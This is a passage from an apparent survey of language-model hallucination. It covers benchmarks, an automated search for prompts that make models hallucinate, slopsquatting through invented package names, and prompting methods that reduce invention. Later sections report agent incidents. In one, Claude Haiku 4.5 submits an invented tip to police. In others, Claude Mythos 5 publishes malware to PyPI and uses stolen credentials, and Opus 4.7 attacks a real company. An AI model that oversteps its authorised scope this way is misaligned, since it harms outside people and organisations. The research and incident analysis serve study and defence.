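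A diagram counted as a hallucination if the model had received an altered version of a process but the diagram was closest to the ordinary one. Ten models each received two altered versions of each of four processes, making 80 attempts for each type of input.

| Input | Standard prompt | Prompt to ignore background knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written descriptions | 27 of 80 | 13 of 80 |
| Event logs | 20 of 80 | 10 of 80 |

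These hallucinations are intrinsic because the diagrams contradict the supplied material. Unlike an invented software package, they also have plenty of support in the training data. Telling the models to rely only on the input halved the number of cases. This instruction added no information, so the models could probably have followed the description without it in the cases it fixed.

A model that did well on ordinary processes did not necessarily follow unusual ones. With written descriptions and the standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's diagrams had an average similarity to the correct process of 0.80 for ordinary processes, the highest of any model, but only 0.33 for reversed processes and 0.11 for shuffled ones. The corresponding scores for o4-mini were 0.53, 0.64 and 0.50. Kourani and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how well it followed the evidence.

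The altered processes are so strange that a sensible assistant might suspect a mistake in the description, but the models had to produce a diagram and had little opportunity to say so. The results are more worrying when a company really does work in an unusual way, because a diagram of the usual process would look right to anyone who hadn't read the description.

### Changing only the evidence

When a document agrees with what a model has learned, a correct summary doesn't show that the model used the document. Gonehal, Wen and Novey, in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, tested for this by giving models identical prompts in which only the evidence changed. Four models summarized 119 lung cancer cases with the clinical evidence and without it. The index is the fraction of a model's hallucinations that the evidence removes. If the hallucination rate is $H_0$ without the evidence and $H_1$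 with it, this fraction is

$$\text{HDI} = \frac{H_0 - H_1}{H_0}.$$

A model that hallucinates in 80% of cases without the evidence and 8% with it would have an index of 0.9. A low index can mean that a model produces much the same unsupported content with or without the evidence, or that it sensibly declines to write a summary without evidence, so there are few hallucinations to remove. To distinguish these cases, the researchers measured how similar the content was with and without the evidence.

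When given the evidence, the four models had fairly similar support rates, with 81.9% to 93.2% of their claims supported. Their index scores varied much more, from 0.336 to 0.984. GPT-5.4 mini had a low index, but the overlap between its two sets of responses was only 3.2%. Gonehal and colleagues conclude that it was abstaining when it had no evidence. Support was judged against the evidence itself, so these rates are source-relative.

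The index helps show whether a model depends on its evidence, but it is a poor measure of safety. If evidence reduces one model's hallucination rate from 90% to 9% and another's from 20% to 4%, the first model has the higher index (0.9 versus 0.8), even though the second hallucinates less both with and without evidence.

The published comparison between two Gemini models has this problem. On the reported figures, Gemini 2.5 Flash seems safer than Gemini 3 Flash with or without the evidence. Its claims had more support when it had the evidence (93.2% against 81.9%), and it made unsupported claims in fewer cases when it didn't (64.8% against 91.5%). Yet Gonehal and colleagues say that the index reverses the models' safety ranking.

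### Citations with and without web search

Many chatbots now find their own documents by searching the web. HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, shows how much this helps on difficult questions that need detailed answers. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. After each of the first two answers, another model writes a follow-up question as the user, so every conversation has three turns.

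The models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and a model judge looked up and read each source. The judge agreed with human annotators 97% of the time on references and 88% on content. This was about as good as could be expected, since the two annotators agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time. However, all of the roughly 120 claims in this check came from answers to research questions, so the judge's accuracy on law and medicine could be different.

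To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each subject except coding, where they used all 200. They checked up to five claims per response. The table shows the share of hallucinated claims, except in the coding column, which shows the share of responses that used a nonexistent package, function or argument. The average combines both rates.

| Model | Average | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
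| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano | 85.1% | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 76.8% | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
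| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

Web search cut Claude's average rate from 60.0% to 30.2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from research and medicine, where a search can find the paper or guideline in question. With search, Claude did slightly worse at coding and GPT-5.2 slightly worse at law, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

These rates are high partly because the questions are difficult and the standard is strict. On legal questions, a claim failed if any detail of its citation was wrong, such as the year, or if the source supported only part of the claim. The rules for research and medicine were similar. The models date from August to December 2025, and newer ones may do better. Larger models generally hallucinated less than smaller ones from the same developer. Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 but made no meaningful difference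 for DeepSeek, and reasoning for longer didn't consistently help. Fan and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning makes answers more detailed, so they contain more claims that could be wrong.

For research questions, the table below separates wrong or nonexistent references from real sources that don't support the claim. The last column is the overall hallucination rate minus the reference failure rate.

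| Model | Reference wrong or nonexistent | Real source, claim unsupported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. It also halved Claude's unsupported claims about real sources, but GPT-5.2's hardly changed. With search, GPT-5.2 nearly always cited a real paper, but nearly half of its claims still attributed something to the paper that wasn't in it. These errors are harder for a user to catch because checking that the paper exists doesn't reveal them.

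Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A model may therefore have had only the title and a short extract, which is a case of relevant but insufficient context. The study also found that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources while GPT more often cited research papers, which probably explains some of the difference between the two.

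### Errors from earlier turns

In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rose over the three turns of a conversation. Fan and colleagues think this is because models build on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the prompt. They cite Sinha and colleagues (2025), who call this self-conditioning. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) described a similar effect within a single answer. A model that started with a wrong answer then made false claims to support it, including some that it could identify as false when asked about them separately.

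In HalluHard, some wrong references from the first turn reappeared later in the conversation. On research questions, the share that reappeared ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek Reasoner (16 of 433) to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning (34 of 166). For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 3.9%. Even though a repeated reference is now in the prompt, it makes more sense to count it as another extrinsic hallucination than as grounded, because a model's own unsupported statements are better left out of the supplied material.

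Repetition can explain only part of the rise, since more than three-quarters of each model's wrong references did not reappear. Some of those that did might also have appeared in a new conversation. An early mistake can also cause later errors without being repeated, for example if the follow-up question asks for more detail about a ruling that the model misdescribed.

The questions also change from turn to turn. In coding, the hallucination rate fell over the conversation. Fan and colleagues explain that these conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing a particular function, which left less room for invention. Follow-up questions in law or medicine may have become harder because they asked for finer details that few sources contain. To measure the effect of earlier errors alone, researchers could correct the first answer in some conversations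 and then ask the same follow-up question in all of them.

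## Deliberately misleading prompts and errors that become actions

An attacker can look for prompts that make a model hallucinate by trying many wordings and keeping the ones that work. Other attacks exploit hallucinations that occur with ordinary prompts. If models often invent the same software package name, an attacker can publish malware under that name and wait for people to install it. The risk is greater with agents, which are models that run commands, fill in forms and take other actions with little supervision. An agent may act on an invented detail before anyone checks it.

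### An automated search for failures

Yao and colleagues published early adversarial work on hallucination in 2023. A recent example is *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, in which Jiho Lee and colleagues automated the search with three models. The target model answers a prompt. The judge gives the answer a score from 0 to 100 for how severely it hallucinates, and explains the score. The editor then rewrites the prompt to draw out a worse hallucination, and the target answers again. If $x_t$ is the prompt in round $t$, $y_t$ the answer, $s_t$ the score, $r_t$ the explanation and $h$ the type of hallucination, the editor $E$ produces

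$$x_{t+1} = E(x_t, y_t, s_t, r_t, h).$$

The search ends after two consecutive drops in the score, or after five rounds for open models and ten for commercial ones. It keeps the edited prompt whose answer scored highest.

Lee and colleagues started from 500 prompts, 50 on each of ten topics such as cooking, crime and sports. The prompts came from seven public datasets and were based on source texts. The researchers removed yes-or-no questions because the search could succeed on those just by getting the target to reverse its answer. In the main test, Mistral 7B was both the target and the editor, and Llama 3.1 8B was the judge.

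They measured extrinsic hallucination against the source, so true statements can count as hallucinations if the source doesn't support them. The mean score for extrinsic hallucination rose from 25.11 for the original prompts to 82.15 for the edited ones. In a separate search for intrinsic hallucinations, which they defined as errors of interpretation or reasoning, the mean rose from 29.06 to 78.85.

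A model that the researchers used to check the 1,000 final answers claim by claim judged 1,352 of 3,821 claims (35%) unsupported by the source, and 577 answers contained at least one such claim. A severity score of 82 therefore doesn't mean that 82% of the answer is made up. The judge's severity scores seem reasonable, since an expert who rescored 50 answers differed from the judge by a median of 4 points. Two other judges gave lower mean scores for extrinsic hallucination after editing, 62 and 73.

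The search also gains from keeping the best of several attempts, since the highest of several noisy scores would usually be higher than the first even if the edits did nothing. In a side test, the editor made 200 rewrites of new prompts without seeing any answers or scores. Only 78 of them (39%) raised the score, while the full search raised it in 82% of cases. Feedback and repeated attempts probably both contributed to the difference.

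From the second round on, the target model received the judge's comments on its previous answer and an instruction to hallucinate less. The search for extrinsic hallucinations succeeded 71% of the time with this feedback and 98% of the time in a smaller test without it. Success usually meant moving the answer into a higher band on a three-band severity scale.

### What the edits changed

Lee and colleagues identified six common kinds of edit, which can overlap. Most fit the three ways a prompt can increase hallucination: asking for something that lacks support, discouraging the model from abstaining, and interfering with its recall.

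| Edit | How it could raise the score |
| --- | --- |
| Cutting source material | Removes support for the answer |
| Asking for details the source lacks | Requires an answer without support |
| Removing instructions to verify claims or abstain | Makes abstention less likely |
| Removing phrases that tie the answer to the source | Invites learned knowledge or invention |
| Recasting the task as a matter of opinion | Invites speculation |
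| Adding inessential text | May distract from the relevant material |

The editor most often cut material (3,595 times) or removed instructions to verify or abstain (3,043 times). It added inessential text 231 times. In the final prompts, 64% still instructed the target to use the source or to abstain if it lacked the answer, down from 86% of the original prompts.

Cutting the source can make a question impossible to answer. An expert reviewed 50 of the final prompts and judged that 43 could be answered from the source, and that only 35 of those didn't also ask for outside information. A stricter, model-assisted check also required the prompt to preserve the source and be logically consistent. Of the 219 prompts that passed, 89 (41%) still led to an answer with unsupported claims.

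These 89 cases are the best evidence that the search finds real failures, because the target could have answered from the source. But they may include intrinsic errors, and some of the unsupported claims may be true background knowledge. To find out how many failures the editing caused, we would need to run the same check on the answers to the original prompts. Those answers had a mean score of about 25 to 29, so some probably contained unsupported claims too.

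### Different models fail on different prompts

An attacker might find prompts using a small, cheap model and then try them on a larger one. To test whether prompts transfer between models, Lee and colleagues gave four other models, including GPT-4o mini, 200 prompts that the search had produced for Mistral 7B. On each of the five models, between 107 and 114 of the prompts scored at least 80.

But the models often failed on different prompts. The rank correlations between their scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.19, where 1 would mean that two models ranked the prompts identically. Only 20 prompts scored at least 80 on all five models. If each model had failed independently, we would expect about

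$$200 \times \frac{107}{200} \times \frac{114}{200} \times \frac{111}{200} \times \frac{114}{200} \times \frac{111}{200} \approx 11,$$

so there is some overlap beyond chance, but not much.

The researchers conclude that each model has its own weak points, and that a search aimed at a particular model is better at finding them. Noise could also explain part of the disagreement, because a model's answer to the same prompt varies from run to run and a small judge adds errors. We would need to know how well the scores correlate when one model answers the same prompts twice. If that correlation were also low, the differences between models would be weaker evidence that each has its own weak points.

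A search for prompts that cause hallucination can succeed even if the model rarely hallucinates. Suppose a model fails on one wording in 20. Someone who tries 50 independent wordings has a chance of $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%, of finding at least one failure, while a user who asks once has a 5% chance. Lee and colleagues stress that their scores measure vulnerability to a search, not how often models hallucinate in ordinary use. The models they tested are also small or fairly old, so the scores are weak evidence about today's strongest models.

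### Attacks through invented package names

When a model invents a software package, an attacker can publish malware under that name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) describes how an attacker can find such names by asking models many coding questions and noting which suggested packages don't exist. When a developer later asks a similar question, a model may suggest one of these names. If the developer installs the package, the malware runs.

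Anyone with an email address can publish packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python, or npm, the one for JavaScript, and neither reviews first-time uploads. Churilov estimates that querying the models at the study's scale would cost an attacker about $1,160. The attack is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

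A coding agent can carry out the last steps on its own. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that if an agent installs the malicious package, the attacker's code may run wherever the agent is working, where it could steal data or reach other systems. Checking that a package exists catches an invented name only until someone registers it.

The attack works only if models invent the same package names repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues published the first large measurement of invented packages in 2025, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. According to Churilov, they found that on average 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. They counted 205,474 different invented names, 81% of which were each produced by only one model.

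Churilov repeated the test in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. A name counted as a hallucination if the registry had no such package when the model produced it. The rates ranged from 3.6% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4 mini, about the same as for commercial models in 2024.

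All five models invented the same 104 package names. These were under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names, but on the published counts they made up 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker could therefore reach users of several companies' models by registering a fairly short list of names. Some can't be registered, though, because four belong to a section of npm that only one organization can use and PyPI blocks some others. Churilov sent an earlier version of the list to PyPI's security team and Socket, a security company, and they judged that an outsider could register 53 of the names.

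Some of these shared names may not strictly be extrinsic hallucinations. Churilov suggests that tutorials and posts sometimes call a package by an informal name, and that several models have learned the same mistake from them. If so, training a model to abstain when it is uncertain may not help, because the model has seen the name many times.

The prompt affects the rate too. In Churilov's test, the models invented 2% to 3% of the packages they mentioned when answering questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and about 5% when answering questions written by a language model. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports a much larger difference for models that run on a user's own computer. These models had hallucination rates of 0% to 10% on routine coding prompts and 40% to 73% on prompts designed to draw out invented packages. If no real package fits such a request, the higher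 rate partly reflects a harder task, as with the nonexistent packages in earlier experiments.

### Do attackers register the names?

Churilov was able to study this because the list of names that all five models had invented was accidentally public from April 30 to November 7, 2026. Most of the other invented names never appeared anywhere. By the end of that period, someone had registered 1 of the 104 names on the list and 24 of the 2,178 others, or about 1% in each case.

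This doesn't show that publishing such a list is safe. The study was too small to reliably detect an effect unless the share of listed names that people registered rose from 1% to about 10%. The open archive that held the list also recorded only 20 downloads, so few attackers may have seen it.

At least one of the 25 registered packages contained malware and was removed by npm. This documents malware published under a name that a model had invented, but it doesn't show that the attacker got the name from a model or that anyone installed the package on a model's advice. Churilov didn't inspect most of the other packages, and some may belong to researchers who registered the names to keep attackers from using them.

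The models also suggested at least 23 packages that had contained malware and that the registries had since removed. The models may not have invented these names, because they could have learned them from text written while the packages were available.

### Agents that act on their own inventions

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of agent hallucination. In a planning hallucination, the agent makes up a premise and acts on it. In a tool-use hallucination, it makes up a tool or a parameter, as with the missing ages in the Phare tests, or passes a tool the wrong input. In a perception hallucination, it misreads what a tool returns. The first two can be extrinsic, while the third is usually intrinsic.

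Qiu and colleagues tested whether models could detect such errors in records of agents' work. The best accuracy was only 72% in English and 65% in Chinese. A model that always answered "uncertain" would have scored 50%, because that answer earned half a point. The researchers inserted the errors into real records, so the results show how hard the errors are to spot, not how often agents make them.

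An incident in July 2026 shows how an invented statement can become an action. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude submitted an invented tip through the form. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

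Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which Claude said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect, and Claude could not have seen anyone, so the claimed sighting was an extrinsic hallucination.

The prompt made invention likely because Claude had to make up a task and carry it out, and completing a tip form meant supplying a tip. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. Claude may have written the tip as sample text rather than from anything like a mistaken memory. If so, the more serious error was sending it to a real police department.

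Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this and similar cases, also treats the submission as the problem. It sorts the cases into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data, and using link shorteners to evade a tool's limits. Of these, only submitting forms clearly gives a model an opportunity to invent facts. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier.

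### Agents that act on a false statement in the prompt

Those break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability, and the false statement came from the prompt. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. The prompt told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet.

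In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 found a document in the test environment that told the fictional company's employees to install a PyPI package that did not exist. Claude published malware under that package's name, expecting the company's systems to install it. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get into the security company's database.

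This resembles slopsquatting, except that Claude got the package name from the document instead of inventing it, and Claude took the role of the attacker. The prompt also supported the belief that the environment was simulated, so repeating that belief was not an extrinsic hallucination, even though it was false.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the false statement had arguably made it reasonable for the models to treat real systems as simulated. In a September 2026 assessment, it concluded instead that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Its researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier conversation. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos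 5 had clearly recognized such signs in only about 1% of cases.

The researchers then reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to publishing the package, and varied the evidence that the target was real. Stronger evidence raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs either way. When one line stated that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

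A false statement in the prompt can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did, because the model often carried on after acknowledging that the statement might be wrong. The prompt also contained evidence against the statement, as it did for the models that repeated a false number of waterlilies despite being shown the picture. To the extent that Mythos 5 misread that evidence, the error was intrinsic.

The model's own earlier text probably mattered as well. The researchers paused the run at different points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had decided to publish the package, up to 88% of answers said they might, but later in the run almost none did. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing in the prompt, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns after it.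 This resembles how earlier errors in a conversation can carry over into later answers, though here the researchers could show the effect directly by moving the reminder.

In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It found the company online after failing to reach the simulated target. Claude recognized that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because the name matched and the site was reachable. The prompt hadn't said which systems were in scope. This unsupported assumption is close to what Qiu and colleagues call a planning hallucination, but it could also be a bad inference from an ambiguous name. When Anthropic's researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Claude went ahead much less often.

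Models can also take harmful actions when testers intentionally give them internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did this. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions that were outside the intended scope and affected real people and organizations. The tests differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the false statement contributed to the earlier break-ins. Measuring that would require running the same task with and without the statement.

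## Instructions that reduce invention and how to test them

If an added instruction makes a model invent less, some of the inventions must have depended on the original wording, because the instruction doesn't change what the model learned in training. The line of caution added to the medical cases with made-up diseases is one example.

An instruction can lower the rate of wrong answers without making the model better at recognizing what it doesn't know. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, point out that withholding answers at random would lower the rate too. They compare a model that answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly, with one that answers 80%, 90% of them correctly. Of all questions, the first answers 0.05% wrongly and about 5% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. The second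 model might be as accurate as the first if it gave only its most confident answers. So when an instruction reduces wrong answers, we also need to know how many correct answers it removes.

### Permission to abstain

The simplest instruction is to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested this on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many on obscure subjects. They also tested their own longer prompt, in which they asked the model how confident it was, listed principles such as making no assumptions without evidence, and announced a score of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. With these scores, the model should answer only if its probability $p$ of being right satisfies $p - (1-p) > 0.4$, or $p > 0.7$.

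Whenever a model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess, which showed how many correct answers it had withheld. The table gives rounded shares of all questions, calculated from the published rates.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct answers withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini, plain question | 45% | 52% | 3% | |
| GPT-5 mini, permission to abstain | 23% | 6% | 71% | 26% |
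| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 36% | 20% | 44% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, plain question | 56% | 44% | 0% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, permission to abstain | 48% | 23% | 30% | 9% |

Permission to abstain nearly eliminated GPT-5 mini's wrong answers, but it also halved its correct ones. I-CALM prevented about four wrong answers for every correct one it withheld, compared with fewer than two for simple permission. Some of that difference is expected, because a model that abstains less often can withhold only its least certain answers. A program that kept the same number of GPT-5 mini's answers as I-CALM, choosing those with the highest stated confidence, did slightly better.

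The simple instruction failed with Llama 3 8B, which then answered only 0.2% of the questions. Other models have the opposite problem and answer questions they should decline. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a test of 100 questions that models were supposed to decline for lack of supporting evidence. When told to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini declined all of them, but the older GPT-3.5 Turbo still answered 38. In a separate test of 50 questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also declined 10% of the answerable ones.

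### Stating the penalty for a wrong answer

A prompt can also specify the penalty for an error, which in theory determines how confident the model should be before answering. Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA by telling models that abstaining would earn 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, which is equivalent to deducting one, three or nine points for an error. They also combined these instructions with the consistency check described earlier.

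The table shows the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In the second and fourth columns of scores, the prompt offered 50% credit for abstaining.

| Model | Plain question | Penalty stated | Consistency check | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

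Stating the penalty improved every model's score. GPT-5 gained 13 points, so its wrong answers fell by 13 percentage points more than its correct ones did. If it gave no more correct answers than before, its wrong answers fell from 44% to at most 31%. These scores don't show how many correct answers it lost. The consistency check did at least as well as the stated penalty for three of the four models, but it takes more computation because the model has to answer twice and compare the answers.

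In all cases but one, models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain from every question. At a penalty of nine points, a negative score means that more than 10% of the attempted answers were wrong, although the announced scoring made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence. A model told how cautious to be may still overestimate its chance of being right.

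### A system prompt for unanswerable questions

SimpleQA and PopQA contain only questions with known answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets with answerable ones for comparison. Some of the unanswerable questions concern unsolved problems or future events, while others have false premises or leave out essential details. A response counts as an abstention if it declines to answer, expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification or corrects the premise.

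Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt that tells the model not to guess without sufficient evidence, and to question the user when a request is nonsensical, underspecified or based on incorrect assumptions. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained on more of the unanswerable questions, without a significant drop in precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate). They consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it fixes the models' weak reasoning about uncertainty.

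Precision can stay stable while needless refusals increase. Suppose a model abstains on 600 of 1,000 unanswerable questions and 20 of 1,000 answerable ones. If a new prompt raises these numbers to 900 and 30, precision stays at 97%, but needless refusals rise by half. Most users would probably accept 10 extra refusals to avoid 300 unsupported answers. The trade-off is less favourable when answerable questions are far more common, as they are in many products.

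### Rewriting the question

Some methods reword the question instead of adding an instruction about abstaining. *DecoPrompt* (Xu and Ma, 2024) tested this on false premises that models could identify as false when asked directly. For example, when the user asked who had invented "ZeroGravity Boots", Llama 2 13B answered that they didn't exist. When the prompt instead introduced the fictional Alexander Whitley as their inventor, the model described him as a renowned innovator. When the introduction was worded slightly differently, the model rejected the claim again.

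DecoPrompt produces several versions of a prompt and uses the one whose wording the model finds least surprising. For a prompt with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_m$, it calculates the average surprise as

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The table shows the hallucination rates before and after this selection. The first type of prompt gives a fictional person a fictional achievement, and the second credits a real book to the wrong celebrity.

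| Model | Fictional achievements | Wrong authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.3% → 0.0% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 14.7% → 11.1% | 49.0% → 45.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.0% → 55.6% | 68.0% → 59.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 38.1% → 10.0% | 49.0% → 41.0% |

Rewording clearly helped in some cases, but most gains were modest. It also worked much less well when a different model selected the wording. Vicuna 13B's rate on fictional achievements fell to 10% when it selected the wording itself, but stayed above 36% when any of the other three models did. This is consistent with the adversarial search for bad prompts, in which different models tended to fail on different wordings.

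For the fictional achievements, the versions came from ten fixed templates, one of which begins "Once upon a time", so the benefit may come partly from avoiding a few templates that encourage fiction. Xu and Ma also didn't test any true claims, so their results don't show whether the selected wordings would make a model reject true claims as well. The four models they tested are now several generations old.

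A later method provides even less evidence about wording. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Structured Reasoning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes adding code that guides the model through a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The correct answer reportedly ranked first for 99.3% of one set of questions, up from 82.4% without the code. The method supplies outside knowledge, so the gain can't be attributed to a clearer prompt, and the measure doesn't account for abstentions. The reported figures are also inconsistent, because the correct answer can't rank first 99.3% of the time but be among the top five only 95.3% of the time.

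### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking a model to reason step by step often improves its accuracy on answerable questions, but it doesn't reliably help with questions the model should decline. Xu and Ma cite a 2023 study by Vu and colleagues in which step-by-step prompts increased hallucination on questions with false premises. An explicit instruction to check the premise lowered performance on questions with valid premises.

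AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Qwen 2.5 32B abstained on an average of 71% of the unanswerable questions in each dataset, while its reasoning version, s1.1, abstained on only 43%. For Llama 3.3 70B and its reasoning version, the figures were 66% and 46%. The average drop was 24 percentage points, even though both reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions. Letting s1.1 reason for longer increased its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

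In one case, s1.1 was asked how fast the top of a sliding ladder was moving, without being given the ladder's length or the speed of its base. The model detected that information was missing, but then tried several common lengths, worked backwards from the multiple-choice options and settled on $6\sqrt{2}$ metres per second. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same general problem in reasoning models that internally recognize a question as unsolvable but don't say so. In these cases, telling the model to think harder is probably less useful than explaining what to do when information is missing.

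Reasoning can also make the remaining errors harder to detect. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) studied programs that flag likely hallucinations using signals such as the probability the model gives to its answer. They scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so a detector that guesses scores 50%.

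| Model, on the MMLU exam questions | Accuracy | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54.6% → 77.4% | 71.8% → 64.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.8% → 91.6% | 80.0% → 76.1% |

Cheng and colleagues also found that, on questions the DeepSeek model still got wrong after reasoning, it gave its chosen answers much higher probabilities than before. Reasoning had therefore made the model more confident in its errors, rather than simply correcting the easy ones and leaving those that were always hard to detect.

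In a wider test on question answering and summarization, detection got worse in 440 of 768 combinations (57%) of model, dataset, prompt and detector. Detectors that rely on the model's assessment of its own answer were affected most. On a question about Walter Matthau's first film, a step-by-step prompt led a model to attribute its wrong answer to reliable sources such as IMDb, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Detectors that compare several answers to the same question were less affected, because the model occasionally gave the correct film. The test covered only open models, so the size of the effect in current commercial systems is uncertain.

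Reasoning can be worth using even if it makes errors harder to detect. Suppose it cuts wrong answers from 45 to 23 per 100, while the share that a detector catches falls from 60% to 40%. The user then sees about 14 undetected errors instead of 18.

### When a model needs an outside check

Instructions can make a model more cautious, but they can't supply facts it lacks. If a model can't tell an invented package from a real one, a more cautious model will decline both. Suppose 90 of 100 requests concern real packages and 10 concern invented ones. A prompt that makes the model decline half of the requests at random prevents 5 inventions and loses 45 useful answers. Looking up each name in the package registry would catch all 10 inventions without losing any useful answers.

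A model without access to the package registry can't verify that a package exists, even when instructed to, and may claim that it has, much like the model that cited IMDb. A separate program has to look up the name. The lookup also catches invented names that the model is confident about. It can't catch an invented name that an attacker has already registered, so a company might allow only packages that its staff have approved.

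Other kinds of invention need different checks. To check a citation, someone has to find the source and read the relevant passage. If a booking tool requires the user's age, only the user can supply it, so the program should reject any value that the user didn't give.

### How to test a prompt

Testing whether an instruction makes a particular model invent more or less requires keeping everything else the same. The following is a reasonable procedure.

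1. Collect questions that the model can answer and questions it should decline. Screen the first group as described earlier, keeping only questions the model always gets right.
2. Write two prompts that differ in one instruction. Use the same questions, documents, model version and settings for both. (The Hallucination Dependence Index does the reverse, by changing the evidence and keeping the instruction.)
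3. If possible, add a third prompt with a harmless instruction of similar length, because even a stray word can change some answers.
4. Run every prompt several times on every question, including new runs of the original prompt. The runs used to select the questions were all correct by design, so reusing them would make any new prompt look worse.
5. Count correct answers, hallucinations, other errors and abstentions separately for each group of questions. Decide beforehand how to count an answer that comes with a warning.
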